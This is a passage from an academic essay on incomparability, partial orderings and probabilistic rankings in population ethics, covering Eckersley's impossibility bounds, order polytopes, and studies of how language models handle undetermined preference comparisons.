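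Their model also answers another argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. The argument uses a sequence of populations, each much larger and slightly worse off than the one before, that runs from excellent lives to barely good ones. If each population is better than the one before, transitivity makes the final one better than the first. Hájek and Rabinowicz answer that some of the populations are only almost better than their predecessors, and that "almost better" is not transitive and can even be circular. For example, ten options can be given ten rankings, where each ranking after the first moves the previous one's top option to the bottom. Each option then ranks above the next in nine of the ten rankings, and the last option also ranks above the first in nine. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call the proposal a step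 forward but argue that it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only "at great cost". One of their reasons is that a different sequence leads to the same conclusion from weaker and more plausible assumptions.

### Why one open comparison is not enough

Suppose a condition requires y to be at least as good as x. A partial ordering can satisfy the condition, violate it by ranking x higher, or leave the pair open. Eckersley calls the last case "uncertain satisfaction". His first theorem is that an ordering that violates none of the requirements in a circle, like the one from A to D, must leave at least two of them open.

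To prove this, label the outcomes w₁ to wₙ, where each must be at least as good as the one before and w₁ must be at least as good as wₙ. Suppose that only the link between wₙ and w₁ is open. All the other links hold, so by transitivity wₙ is at least as good as w₁. The ordering therefore compares the two, which contradicts the assumption that their link is open. The same reasoning applies to any other link.

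In the circle from A to D, for example, the first three steps determine how D compares with A, so an ordering that keeps those steps cannot leave that comparison open.

Eckersley writes every link in the circle as "at least as good as". If ties are possible, the circle is not a contradiction, because all the outcomes could be equally good. A contradiction requires at least one strict link, as when Egalitarian Dominance ranks D above C. His formal definition avoids the problem by forbidding ties between different outcomes, but then the contradiction depends partly on that rule, not only on the moral principles.

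For the four populations alone, any two links can be left open. This cuts the circle into two separate chains, and nothing forces a comparison between them. But the conditions apply to all possible populations, and the theorem does not show that all of these can be partially ordered without violating a condition. Eckersley suggests that Broome's "vague neutral-level theory" fits the result, and a calculation supports this suggestion.

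On Broome's theory, adding a person makes an outcome better if that person's welfare is above a neutral level, but this level is vague. We can model the theory as a set of critical-level views, one for each critical level from 0 to 10, and accept only the comparisons on which they all agree.

| Comparison | Value of the first minus value of the second | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B with A | 1,001,000 − 1,000,000c | Open: B is ahead only if c is below 1.001 |
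| C with B | 901,000 | C is better |
| D with C | 1,001,000 | D is better |
| D with A | 2,903,000 − 1,000,000c | Open: D is ahead only if c is below 2.903 |

Exactly two links are open. The longer circle from V to Z also has exactly two, W with X and Y with Z.

The model does not violate any of the four conditions for other populations either. Inequality Aversion and Egalitarian Dominance compare populations of the same size, so the critical level cancels out and both hold. When c is 0, making everyone better off and adding people with good lives never makes an outcome worse, so there is no case where Dominance Addition fails on every view. When c is 10, a population of barely good lives is never better than one of excellent lives, so there is no case where Quality fails on every view. The range of c has to be wide, because B would be worse than A on every view if the range started at 5,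 and D would be better than A on every view if it stopped at 2.

The number of open comparisons can also differ from the number of conditions in doubt. An open comparison fully satisfies the weaker, "not worse" reading of Dominance Addition, so only Quality is in doubt.

Broome pointed out a drawback of open comparisons of this kind when he called such neutrality "greedy". Suppose that the 1,000 people in A fall from 100 to 60, while 10,000 people at 5 come into existence. The total rises by 10,000 if c is 0 and falls by 90,000 if c is 10, so the comparison is open. The new outcome is therefore not worse than A, even though everyone who already existed is much worse off and the new people's lives are barely good.

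How far leaving comparisons open avoids violating the conditions depends on what an open comparison represents. If it represents ignorance, the correct total ordering still violates a condition, though nobody knows which one. Vagueness helps little more, because every precise critical level violates Dominance Addition or Quality, so one of them fails even though it is not settled which. If Raz or Chang is right, the ranking need not reverse any comparison that the conditions require, but it still lacks some of them. Eckersley's description mixes these accounts. He says that the comparison "cannot be known with certainty", which suggests ignorance, but he also has in mind a person torn between objectives that cannot be traded off.

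### Acting when a comparison is open

A partial ordering does rule out some actions. A hospital that cares only about length of life and cost should not choose the drug, because surgery is better on both counts. But the ordering gives it no reason to choose surgery over palliative care or the reverse. Eckersley considers this the largest difficulty with partial orderings. He lists several things an agent could do:

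- do nothing
- ask a human supervisor
- choose at random
- search harder for an action that is clearly preferable
- treat the open options as equally good
- if it is very capable, do research to break the tie.

Wang admits that none of these is ideal, though he expects some to be workable in some applications. For a sick patient, doing nothing may be worse than either treatment. Searching for a better option can succeed, since a surgeon who charges £12,000 less would settle the choice under the formulas above. A supervisor, however, may also be unable to rank the options. Wang adds that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would defeat its purpose and could be dangerous.

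If an agent treats two options as equally good whenever the ranking leaves their comparison open, it can end up with a worse option than it started with. With the two raw objectives, it might swap surgery for palliative care and later swap palliative care for the drug, because it counts the options in each swap as equal. The drug is more expensive than surgery and its benefits don't last as long. To avoid this, the agent has to remember what it gave up and refuse anything worse.

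Wang thinks choosing at random seems fine for a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, but out of place for Sartre's student. People in the student's position sometimes deliberate until they prefer one option, and change their priorities in the process. Wang argues that no existing AI agent can revise its objectives this way, and that an agent with this ability might move them away from what people want. Some value trade-offs might also be for people to make, even if a machine could make them.

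### Tests on language models

Wang also argues that AI agents built as optimisers cannot recognise incomparability. An agent that maximises one weighted score always finds a winner or a tie. An agent that lists the Pareto front, the options that no other option beats on all objectives, cannot tell whether two of them are incomparable, equally good or clearly ranked. But Wang's own ensemble is made of ordinary scoring formulas, so the obstacle is the reduction to a single score, not necessarily optimisation itself.

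Wang's paper is conceptual and has no experiments. It treats language models separately because they predict text and do not pursue the objectives in question. Other researchers have tested whether these models at least report that a comparison is open.

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four language models released in 2025 a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. Suppose someone ranks pizza first, then sushi, tiramisu and burgers. They would prefer pizza and tiramisu to sushi and burgers, because each item in the first bundle can be matched with a lower-ranked item in the second. The ranking doesn't determine whether they would prefer pizza and burgers to sushi and tiramisu, because that depends on how much more they like each dish than the next.

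The models almost always answered correctly when one bundle was better item by item. When the answer was undetermined, each model identified this in at most 20 per cent of cases. They usually chose the bundle that contained the highest-ranked item, even when it held only that item and the other held around 20. Few responses mentioned that this choice relied on an assumption. Rewriting the lists as a story about someone choosing a meal made no real difference for the two models the researchers retested. Letting models write code did not help either, because they built the same assumption into their programs.

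A second test came closer to a partial ordering. Hosseini and colleagues listed comparisons among 100 items and asked whether one item was preferred to another. A chain of comparisons settled some pairs, and others had no chain in either direction. The table gives the share of correct answers with 150 listed comparisons, where the settled pairs had chains of length nine. The multiple-choice version included an option for not having enough information to decide.

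| Model | Open pairs, free answer | Open pairs, multiple choice | Settled pairs, free answer | Settled pairs, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B scored well on open pairs mainly because they often stopped before finding a chain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the chains but gave an answer even when there was none, and when it had the option to decline, it declined too often. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro got everything right in the multiple-choice version.

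These tests measure whether a model detects that no answer follows from the information given. The person in the example might well have a preference between the two meals that can't be inferred from the list. A model could therefore pass every test without being able to distinguish missing information from real incomparability.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) studied choices in which the facts were given and the values conflicted. They asked language models which of two patients should get the only available kidney, when the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times. People chose against the majority in 17.3 per cent of their answers, while the eight models reported did so in 0.2 to 6.2 per cent of theirs.

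The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in most of the scenarios, but the models rarely did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, but still much less than people did. Indecision remained uncommon among the models when the researchers replaced the coin flip with statements such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information."

Fine-tuning helped only in part. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each. With a coin flip available, accuracy rose from 41–46 per cent to 56–66 per cent. The models had never chosen the coin flip before fine-tuning and often did afterwards, but in more than 60 per cent of those cases the person had chosen one of the options. They also missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of these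 errors may be unavoidable, since two simple classifiers trained only on this data reached just 64 and 67 per cent accuracy.

Choosing a coin flip is also ambiguous. Someone may do so because the patients seem equally deserving, their claims seem incomparable, the right answer is unclear, or a lottery seems fair. The study shows that these models were more decisive than people, but it does not show which of these judgements the models lacked.

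## Giving each comparison a probability

A partial ordering leaves a comparison open whether one option is very probably better or the case is evenly balanced. Eckersley's second remedy distinguishes these situations by giving every comparison a number. He writes this uncertain ordering as a function Z:

Z(a, b) = P(a is better than b)

Z(b, a) = 1 − Z(a, b)

For the hospital's three treatments, Z(surgery, drug) = 0.7 and Z(drug, surgery) = 0.3.

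The model assumes that one total ordering is correct, though Eckersley allows that we may be unable to know which one. The probabilities reflect whatever philosophical and practical evidence the agent has. A machine-learning system can learn Z from many people's answers about real or hypothetical cases, without anyone writing down a list of objectives. Z also takes far less space to store than a distribution over orderings, since ten outcomes form 45 pairs but have more than 3.6 million possible orderings.

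### Ties counted as half

Because Z(a, b) and Z(b, a) must add up to 1, no probability is left for the two outcomes being equally good. For simplicity, Eckersley sets Z to 0.5 when two outcomes appear exactly equal. An agent that is certain of a tie then has the same Z as an agent that is certain one outcome is better but has no idea which. But a small improvement to one outcome would make only the first agent certain which is better.

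Counting a tie as half loses more information when an agent is only partly confident of the tie. Suppose that Susan, the doctor who thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts fully or not at all, can relieve a chimpanzee's pain with no downside for anyone. If its welfare counts, relieving the pain is better. If not, the two options are equally good. Counting the tie as half gives 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. An agent that thinks relieving the pain is better with probability 0.75 and worse with probability 0.25 gets the same number, even though only Susan is certain that relieving the pain is not a mistake.

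A third probability, for equality, solves this problem. The agent then has three probabilities for each pair, which add up to 1: that a is better, that b is better, and that they are equally good. Susan's are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, while the other agent's are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Eckersley's single number is the probability that a is better plus half the probability of a tie. It is 0.75 for both agents, so you can't recover the three probabilities from it. An agent that also thinks a and b might be incomparable needs a fourth probability.

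### The triangle inequality

A table of pairwise probabilities is coherent if a single distribution over orderings would produce all of them. If a system learns each probability separately, the table may be incoherent.

A simple argument gives a condition that every coherent table must satisfy. Take any ordering without ties that puts a above c, and consider where b stands. If b is below a, the ordering puts a above b. If b is above a, it is also above c. So every ordering that counts toward Z(a, c) also counts toward Z(a, b) or Z(b, c), and therefore:

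Z(a, c) ≤ Z(a, b) + Z(b, c)

Mathematicians call this the triangle inequality, after the rule that one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two together.

Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that a is better than b, that b is better than c, and that c is better than a. By the triangle inequality, Z(c, a) can be at most Z(c, b) + Z(b, a) = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, but the agent assigns it 0.9. The limit is 0.2 because orderings with b above a have a total probability of 0.1, and so do orderings with c above b. The remaining orderings, with a total probability of at least 0.8, all put a above b and b above c, so they also put a above c.

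For three options there is a quick way to check a table. Write abc for the ordering with a first, b second and c last. The orderings abc, bca and cab each agree with two of the three comparisons in the circle (a over b, b over c, c over a), and the other three orderings each agree with one. So:

Z(a, b) + Z(b, c) + Z(c, a) = 1 + P(abc) + P(bca) + P(cab)

In a coherent table, the sum therefore lies between 1 and 2. Going round the hospital's three treatments gives 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.7, which is within this range. The agent with 0.9 at each step has a sum of 2.7, which is too high. Eckersley extends the inequality to longer chains and uses it to derive his bound that, in a circle of n conditions, at least one has a violation probability of 1/n or more.

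The inequality still holds when ties count as half, because this gives the same numbers as breaking each tie at random. It also holds for probabilities of "strictly better" when ties have a probability of their own. But it can fail when some comparisons are open. Under the two raw objectives of length of life and cost, surgery is better than the drug, but palliative care is incomparable with both. Surgery is then better than the drug with probability 1, but it is better than palliative care with probability 0, and palliative care is better than the drug with probability 0, so the inequality would require 1 ≤ 0 + 0.

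A different version of the inequality still holds in this case:

P(a is better than b) + P(b is better than c) − P(a is better than c) ≤ 1

*Primary Facets of Order Polytopes* (Doignon and Rexhep, 2015) lists it among the inequalities for both partial and total orderings. For total orderings without ties, the two versions are equivalent.

### A solid made of orderings

With three options, a table has three independent numbers, Z(a, b), Z(b, c) and Z(c, a), so we can picture the table as a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. If an agent is certain of an ordering, its table is at a corner of the cube. The ordering abc, for example, is the corner (1, 1, 0). Six of the eight corners are orderings, and the other two, (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), are circles.

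If an agent spreads its credence over several orderings, its table is the average of their corners, weighted by credence. The coherent tables therefore form a solid with six corners, which is the cube with the two corners that represent circular comparisons sliced off. The triangle inequality determines where the cuts are. The point (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) is in one of the removed pieces, so that table is incoherent.

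This solid is the linear ordering polytope for three options. A polytope is a shape with flat faces in any number of dimensions, and this one has a dimension for each pair of options. As Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues explain in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017), its corners are the orderings and its points are exactly the coherent tables. Each face corresponds to an inequality that every coherent table must satisfy. Doignon and Rexhep collect the known numbers of faces.

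| Options | Orderings (corners) | Inequalities (faces) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 | 20 |
| 5 | 120 | 40 |
| 6 | 720 | 910 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 87,472 |
| 8 | 40,320 | at least 488,602,996 |

For up to five options, every face comes from the triangle inequality or the rule that probabilities cannot be negative. A table that satisfies both is therefore coherent, a result that Doignon and Rexhep credit to Dridi (1980). With six options, only 70 of the 910 faces are of these two kinds. This makes five a convenient number for experiments. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* used five items in each category and up to 15 choices for each pair, and Song and colleagues used sets of five gambles.

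A table of probabilities for six options can pass the triangle test and still be incoherent. In an invented example, an agent compares three drugs, A, B and C, and a cheap copy of each, a, b and c. The agent is certain that each drug is better than the copies of the other two, so that A, for example, is better than b and c. It gives every other comparison a probability of 0.5, including the comparison of each drug with its own copy. Every group of three options satisfies the triangle inequality.

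But at most one copy can be better than its original. Suppose a is better than A. Since B is better than a and A is better than b, B must be better than b. By the same reasoning, C is better than c. The probabilities that a is better than A, that b is better than B, and that c is better than C therefore cannot add up to more than 1, yet the agent gives each of them 0.5. The table violates what Doignon and Rexhep call a 3-fence inequality.

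Nobody has found a concise test that works for any number of options. Totschnig, Vasishta and Vetta (2024), in *Matrix Rationalization via Partial Orders*, date the problem to the 1950s and say that researchers have not found a good characterisation in over 60 years. Doignon and Rexhep explain that a short list of inequalities is unlikely to exist because it would give a fast way to find the ordering that disagrees least with a given collection of rankings. That task belongs to a class of problems for which most computer scientists think no fast method exists.

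A computer can still test a particular table by searching for suitable probabilities for all the orderings. Davis-Stober and colleagues shrink the search by treating each ordering as a path through a network. For example, each point can stand for the set of options already ranked, and each link for adding the next option. Eight options have 40,320 orderings, but this network has only 1,024 links.

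Giving ties their own probability makes the task harder. In *Derivations of large classes of facet defining inequalities*, Escobedo and Yasmin (2020) studied rankings that allow ties. The basic rules, which include a version of the triangle inequality, are enough only for three options. Four options require 106 inequalities in nine classes, and Davis-Stober and colleagues report more than 75,000 inequalities for five.

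Eckersley writes that if a system's outputs break the bounds, we can no longer interpret them as probabilities over a well-defined ordering. He accepts that always keeping a full distribution over orderings may be computationally inconvenient. A system might instead hold a sparse, changing set of comparisons and treat transitivity as an aspiration. It might then need to keep records and "regret" past actions that no longer seem best.

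An incoherent table might also come from an agent that leaves some comparisons open but has to answer anyway. Totschnig and colleagues model voters with partial orderings, who may answer either way when they have no preference. Suppose the answers always favour a over b, b over c and c over a. No total ordering fits, but a single voter does if she ranks a above b and leaves c uncompared with both. Because a voter who leaves every comparison open fits any table, the researchers find the smallest limit on the number of mutually uncompared options that still lets voters fit the table. The limit is 1 for a coherent table and 2 for this cycle.

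### Different beliefs with the same numbers

Even a coherent table of pairwise probabilities can fit very different beliefs about how the options rank, because it contains fewer independent numbers than a probability distribution over the possible orderings. With three options, the table has three and the distribution has five. With five options, the table has 10 and the distribution has 119.

In Susan's choice about the vial, let a be giving it all to Anne, b splitting it, and c giving it all to Charlotte, the chimpanzee. Susan divides her credence equally between the orderings abc and cba, so every pairwise probability is 0.5. An agent that thinks all six orderings equally likely has the same pairwise probabilities, and so does one that divides its credence equally among bac, bca, acb and cab.

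| Distribution | Every pairwise probability | Probability that b is best | Probability that b is worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc and cba, 1/2 each | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| All six orderings, 1/6 each | 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| bac, bca, acb and cab, 1/4 each | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Pairwise numbers therefore do not determine how likely an option is to be best, which matters for any rule based on choosing the option most likely to be best. In this example, they imply only that b's probability of being best is between 0 and 0.5. An agent with Susan's credences knows that b is a compromise, whereas the agent in the last row thinks b is either the best or the worst.

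The table also omits how the comparisons depend on one another. If Susan learned that a was better than b, she would know the whole ordering. If an agent that started with all six orderings equally likely learned the same thing, it would have three left, and its probability that a is better than c would rise only from 1/2 to 2/3. An agent deciding whether to ask a question needs to know how far the answer would narrow down the orderings, and it cannot work this out from the pairwise probabilities alone.

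### Coherent beliefs that form a circle

A coherent agent can also find that its most probable comparisons go round in a circle. Suppose the orderings abc, bca and cab each have a probability of 1/3. Two of them put a above b, two put b above c, and two put c above a, so:

Z(a, b) = Z(b, c) = Z(c, a) = 2/3

The sum is exactly 2, the highest possible value for a coherent table. Whichever option the agent picks, some other option is better with probability 2/3. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785, with possible orderings in place of voters. None of the orderings is circular and the agent has made no mistake, but it needs a rule for choosing that goes beyond following the more probable side of each comparison.

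A table can also be incoherent without containing a circle. Suppose Z(a, b) and Z(b, c) are both 0.9 and Z(a, c) is 0.6. The more probable comparisons give the ordering abc, but the table is incoherent because Z(a, c) has to be at least 0.8. Song and colleagues point out that neither coherence nor the absence of circles guarantees the other. Eckersley remarks that an agent which breaks the bounds would show "non-transitive preferences". This is true of the agent with 0.9 for all three comparisons, but not of every agent that breaks the bounds.

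The difference affects how we should read tests of language models. Song and colleagues took the probabilities of 20 models' choices directly from the models' outputs instead of estimating them from repeated answers. They tested transitivity by four standards of different strictness and report substantial violations in many of the models. Under one standard, if a is preferred to b and b to c, each with a probability of at least 0.9, then a must also be preferred to c with a probability of at least 0.9.

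A coherent agent can fail that standard. If it gives the ordering abc a probability of 0.8, and bca and cab 0.1 each, then Z(a, b) and Z(b, c) are 0.9 but Z(a, c) is 0.8. Song and colleagues defend the strict threshold because, they argue, language models' probabilities are free of the noise and fatigue that affect human answers. That may be a good reason to expect more consistency from a model, but some distribution over orderings may still fit the choices of a model that fails the test.

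### Mixtures of orderings in language models

If a model's choices form circles, they may come from several consistent orderings rather than from noise around one. Chawla, Thompson and Young tested this idea in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). They gave seven open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) four tasks, each with 50 items. Two tasks asked for judgements about which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car. The other two asked factual questions about which of two American cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, with four wordings of the prompt and the items in both orders.

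The first test was whether one score per item, plus independent random noise, could explain the answers. Any such model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity: if a beats b and b beats c, each at least half the time, then a must beat c at least as often as a beats b and at least as often as b beats c. The language models' answers violated this condition by more than chance would explain in nearly all cases, and fixing the wording and the order of the items did not remove the violations. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

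This result counts against a single score with independent noise, but it does not show that a mixture of orderings would fit. The condition is much stricter than the triangle inequality. The hospital's credences are coherent but still break it, because palliative care is better than surgery with probability 0.6 and surgery is better than the drug with probability 0.7, but palliative care is better than the drug with probability only 0.6. A table that breaks the condition may therefore be coherent or incoherent, and Chawla and colleagues did not test the triangle inequality directly.

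The fitted model is a mixture of up to five components. Each answer comes from one component, chosen at random with fixed weights. Each component has its own score for every item, and the gap between two items' scores determines the probability of choosing one over the other, as in the Bradley–Terry model, except that a fair coin flip sometimes decides the answer instead. Each component is therefore a noisy ordering of the items rather than a strict one.

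The next table gives the effective number of components for each model and task. The number is 1 if one component has all the weight and 2 if two components share it equally. An asterisk marks a fit that did not meet the researchers' standards of reliability.

| Model | Whom to sacrifice | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
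| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

For comparison, the researchers fitted the same model to people's answers about whom to sacrifice. The largest component, with 59 per cent of the weight, favoured saving children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 per cent, favoured saving doctors and executives over them. Gemma 4 31B had a single component, which resembled the larger human one. Combined rankings could hide such differences. Two language models could have similar combined rankings but differ in some components, or have different combined rankings but share a component.

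More than one component does not necessarily mean more than one set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest American city, 41st in its main component but third in two others with a combined weight of 41 per cent. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion about particular items, but they interpret the components on the moral task as coherent, distinct systems of value. The statistics are the same in both cases, so this interpretation depends on what the components look like. Those of Gemma 3 12B fitted neither of the main human patterns.

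The researchers also tested prediction by repeatedly hiding a fifth of the pairs, fitting the models to the rest and predicting the hidden answers. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single set of scores, with or without the coin flips. The gains were largest for half-lives and for the question of whom to sacrifice. For jokes and city populations they were small or absent, even though the fitted mixtures had several components for five of the seven models on jokes and four on populations.

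Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish several orderings from noise correlated across items, and that they have no independent evidence for the components. On artificial data, their method recovered up to four components well, did worse with five, and failed when coin flips dominated.

Another limit is that different distributions can produce the same pairwise numbers, and the fitting method uses only the number of times each item beat each other item. A language model that answered from the ordering abc half the time and from cba the other half would, on average, produce the same counts as one that flipped a coin for every comparison. The components the method finds therefore depend partly on its assumptions about scores and noise. Asking a model to rank three or more items in a single answer would help, because each answer would give a whole ordering.

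The weights also describe how often a model answers in a certain way, not how confident it is that an ordering is correct. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if they had several orderings. They suggest that the variety comes from training on text by millions of people with incompatible values and on feedback from many annotators, but their experiments did not test this.

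## How much uncertainty an impossibility theorem forces

Unlike a partial ordering, which can leave links in a circle undecided, an uncertain ordering must assign every link a probability. An agent would ideally be nearly sure of all four links in the circle from A to D, but Eckersley's second theorem limits how sure it can be.

A condition's violation probability is the probability that the correct ordering breaks it. If the condition requires D to be better than C, this probability is Z(C, D). The theorem shows that when n required comparisons form a circle, every uncertain ordering gives at least one of them a violation probability of 1/n or more. With four comparisons, for example, the agent must be 75 per cent sure or less of at least one.

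### Two proofs

Label the outcomes w₁ to wₙ, where each has to be better than the one before and w₁ has to be better than wₙ. Let v₁ be the probability that w₁ is better than w₂, which would break the first link, and so on up to vₙ, the probability that wₙ is better than w₁. Eckersley extends the triangle inequality along the chain:

Z(w₁, wₙ) ≤ v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ₋₁

The left side is the probability that the last link holds, so:

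vₙ ≥ 1 − (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ₋₁)

Lowering the violation probabilities along the chain therefore raises the minimum for the last link. Eckersley looks for the values that make the largest of the n probabilities as small as possible, a minimax problem. These values are all equal, because otherwise the agent could lower the largest by raising a smaller one. If each is v, then v = 1 − (n − 1)v, so v = 1/n.

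There is a shorter proof. Every total ordering breaks at least one link in the circle. Whichever ordering is correct, the number of broken links is at least 1, so the expected number is also at least 1. But the expected number of broken links is the sum of the violation probabilities:

v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ ≥ 1

If n numbers add up to at least 1, they cannot all be below 1/n.

The bound on the sum is more informative than the bound on the largest violation probability. If an agent is certain that D is better than C, the other three violation probabilities must still add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 1/3. If no violation probability is 1, at least two must be above zero. This matches the earlier result that a partial ordering violating none of the links must leave at least two open.

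An incoherent agent can appear to beat the bound. For example, the agent that is 90 per cent sure of each step in a circle of three has violation probabilities that add up to only 0.3. Eckersley's proof needs only the triangle inequality, so it covers slightly more cases than the short proof, including some incoherent tables such as the one for the six drugs.

Both proofs assume that the correct ranking is total. Suppose an agent gives credence 0.6 to total orderings and 0.4 to a partial ordering like Broome's, which leaves the doubtful links open instead of reversing them. Its violation probabilities then need to add up to only 0.6, and with four links the largest could be as low as 0.15.

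### Reaching the bound

Eckersley proves that no agent can do better than 1/n, but doesn't prove that 1/n is achievable. A simple construction shows that it is. Cutting a circle of n outcomes at one link leaves an ordering that breaks only that link, and there are n places to cut. If the agent gives each of the n resulting orderings a probability of 1/n, every link fails with probability exactly 1/n.

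| Ordering, best first | Probability | Link it breaks | Condition behind the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, C, B, A | 1/4 | A at least as good as D | Quality |
| A, D, C, B | 1/4 | B at least as good as A | Dominance Addition |
| B, A, D, C | 1/4 | C at least as good as B | Inequality Aversion |
| C, B, A, D | 1/4 | D better than C | Egalitarian Dominance |

An agent with these credences is 75 per cent sure of each link and certain that exactly one of them is false.

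The result is much older than Eckersley's paper. In *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox*, Usiskin (1964) found that when majorities prefer each of n candidates to the next in a cycle, the smallest majority can be at most (n − 1)/n of the voters, and that this figure is "easily achievable".

The table covers only four populations, while the conditions apply to all possible ones. The bound of 1/4 is still exact, because for each condition, some ranking of all populations breaks only that condition. Ranking by total welfare breaks only Quality. Critical-level utilitarianism with a level of 10 breaks only Dominance Addition. Ranking populations by their best-off member breaks only Inequality Aversion. Ranking all populations as equally good breaks only Egalitarian Dominance, since the other three conditions never require one population to be strictly better than another.

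An agent that divides its credence equally among these four rankings has a violation probability of exactly 1/4 for every condition. But it then thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a population in torment is no worse than a happy one, which hardly anyone believes. An agent that is sure of Egalitarian Dominance has to accept a violation probability of at least 1/3 for one of the other conditions.

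### Counting conditions instead of links

The short proof works for any n conditions that cannot all hold together, even without a circle. At least one of them fails whatever the correct ordering is, so their violation probabilities again add up to at least 1. The bound therefore extends to the six conditions of Arrhenius's 2000 article, including the "if … then" rule, and at least one of the six has a violation probability of 1/6 or more.

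Logicians proved a general version of this before Eckersley. *On the Measure of Conflicts* (Hunter and Konieczny, 2010) credits it to a 2002 paper by Knight. If n statements are inconsistent together but become consistent when any one of them is removed, then the highest p for which every statement can have probability at least p is (n − 1)/n.

If a smaller group of the n statements already conflicts, the agent must be more uncertain. Hunter and Konieczny give the example of "a and b", "neither a nor b" and "a but not b". Any two of these exclude each other, so the three probabilities add up to at most 1. At least one statement must therefore have a violation probability of at least 2/3, rather than just 1/3.

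Counting conditions and counting links can give very different results when one condition supplies many links. For example, the argument that leads to the Repugnant Conclusion through a long sequence of populations might have 99 steps, all justified by the principle that a large enough gain in numbers makes up for a slight loss of welfare. The hundredth link is the claim that the first population is better than the last.

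Each link can have a violation probability as low as 0.01. But the principle and the hundredth link cannot both hold, so at least one of them has a violation probability of 1/2 or more. If the 100 orderings that break one link each are equally likely, the principle fails with probability 0.99, because a single bad step refutes it. Dividing the sequence into smaller steps makes each step seem safer but does not make the principle more likely to hold.

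The number of conditions also depends on how we write them. Joining all four with "and" gives a single condition with a violation probability of 1. Hunter and Konieczny describe other measures of inconsistency that give a set of statements and their conjunction the same score. A bound of 1/n lacks this property, so it is hard to use for comparing how serious two impossibility theorems are.

### When the doubts are independent

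An agent can reach the bound only if its doubts about different links are closely connected. In the table of four orderings, if one link fails, the other three hold. An agent might instead be unsure about the value of each outcome separately, as if each had its own margin of error.

Even when the values of the options are independent, each option in a circle can be more likely than not to be better than the next. Suppose b is certainly worth 2. Option a is worth 3 with probability 0.618 and otherwise 0, and option c is worth 1 with probability 0.618 and otherwise 4. Then a is better than b, b is better than c, and c is better than a, each with probability 0.618. Usiskin calculated that this is the highest probability all three comparisons can reach when the values are independent, and gave the corresponding figures for longer circles.

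The next table converts his figures into violation probabilities and shows how small the largest one in a circle can be. The last column is for models that give each outcome one score and add the same kind of random noise to every score.

| Links in the circle | Any distribution over orderings | Independent values | One score each, same noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.382 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
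| 10 | 0.1 | 0.268 | 0.5 |
| As the number grows without limit | approaches 0 | approaches 0.25 | 0.5 |

The last column holds because, in such a model, the outcome with the higher score is more likely than not to be the better one. Scores cannot keep rising all the way round a circle, so at least one link requires an outcome to be better than another whose score is at least as high. That link has a violation probability of at least 0.5.

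The usual kind of reward model works this way. When fitted to the hypothetical survey about A, B, C and D, it predicted only 35 per cent agreement that A is better than D, or a violation probability of 0.65. However many answers researchers collect, it cannot represent mild doubt about every link, and must give at least one link no better than even odds.

### Turning probabilities into definite comparisons

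An agent that simplifies its beliefs by treating a as better than b whenever Z(a, b) reaches some threshold can still end up with a circular ranking. With the four equally likely orderings and a threshold of 0.75, it accepts all four links in the circle. To rule out a circle of n outcomes, the threshold has to exceed (n − 1)/n, which is 0.9 for ten outcomes and 0.99 for a hundred.

Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, prove a general form of this result. Suppose k is the size of the largest inconsistent set of statements that becomes consistent if we remove any one of them. Then an agent that accepts only statements with probability above (k − 1)/k never contradicts itself. For comparisons among n outcomes, k is n, because the longest circle goes through all of them. They note that Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic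 of belief*, had used similar formulas.

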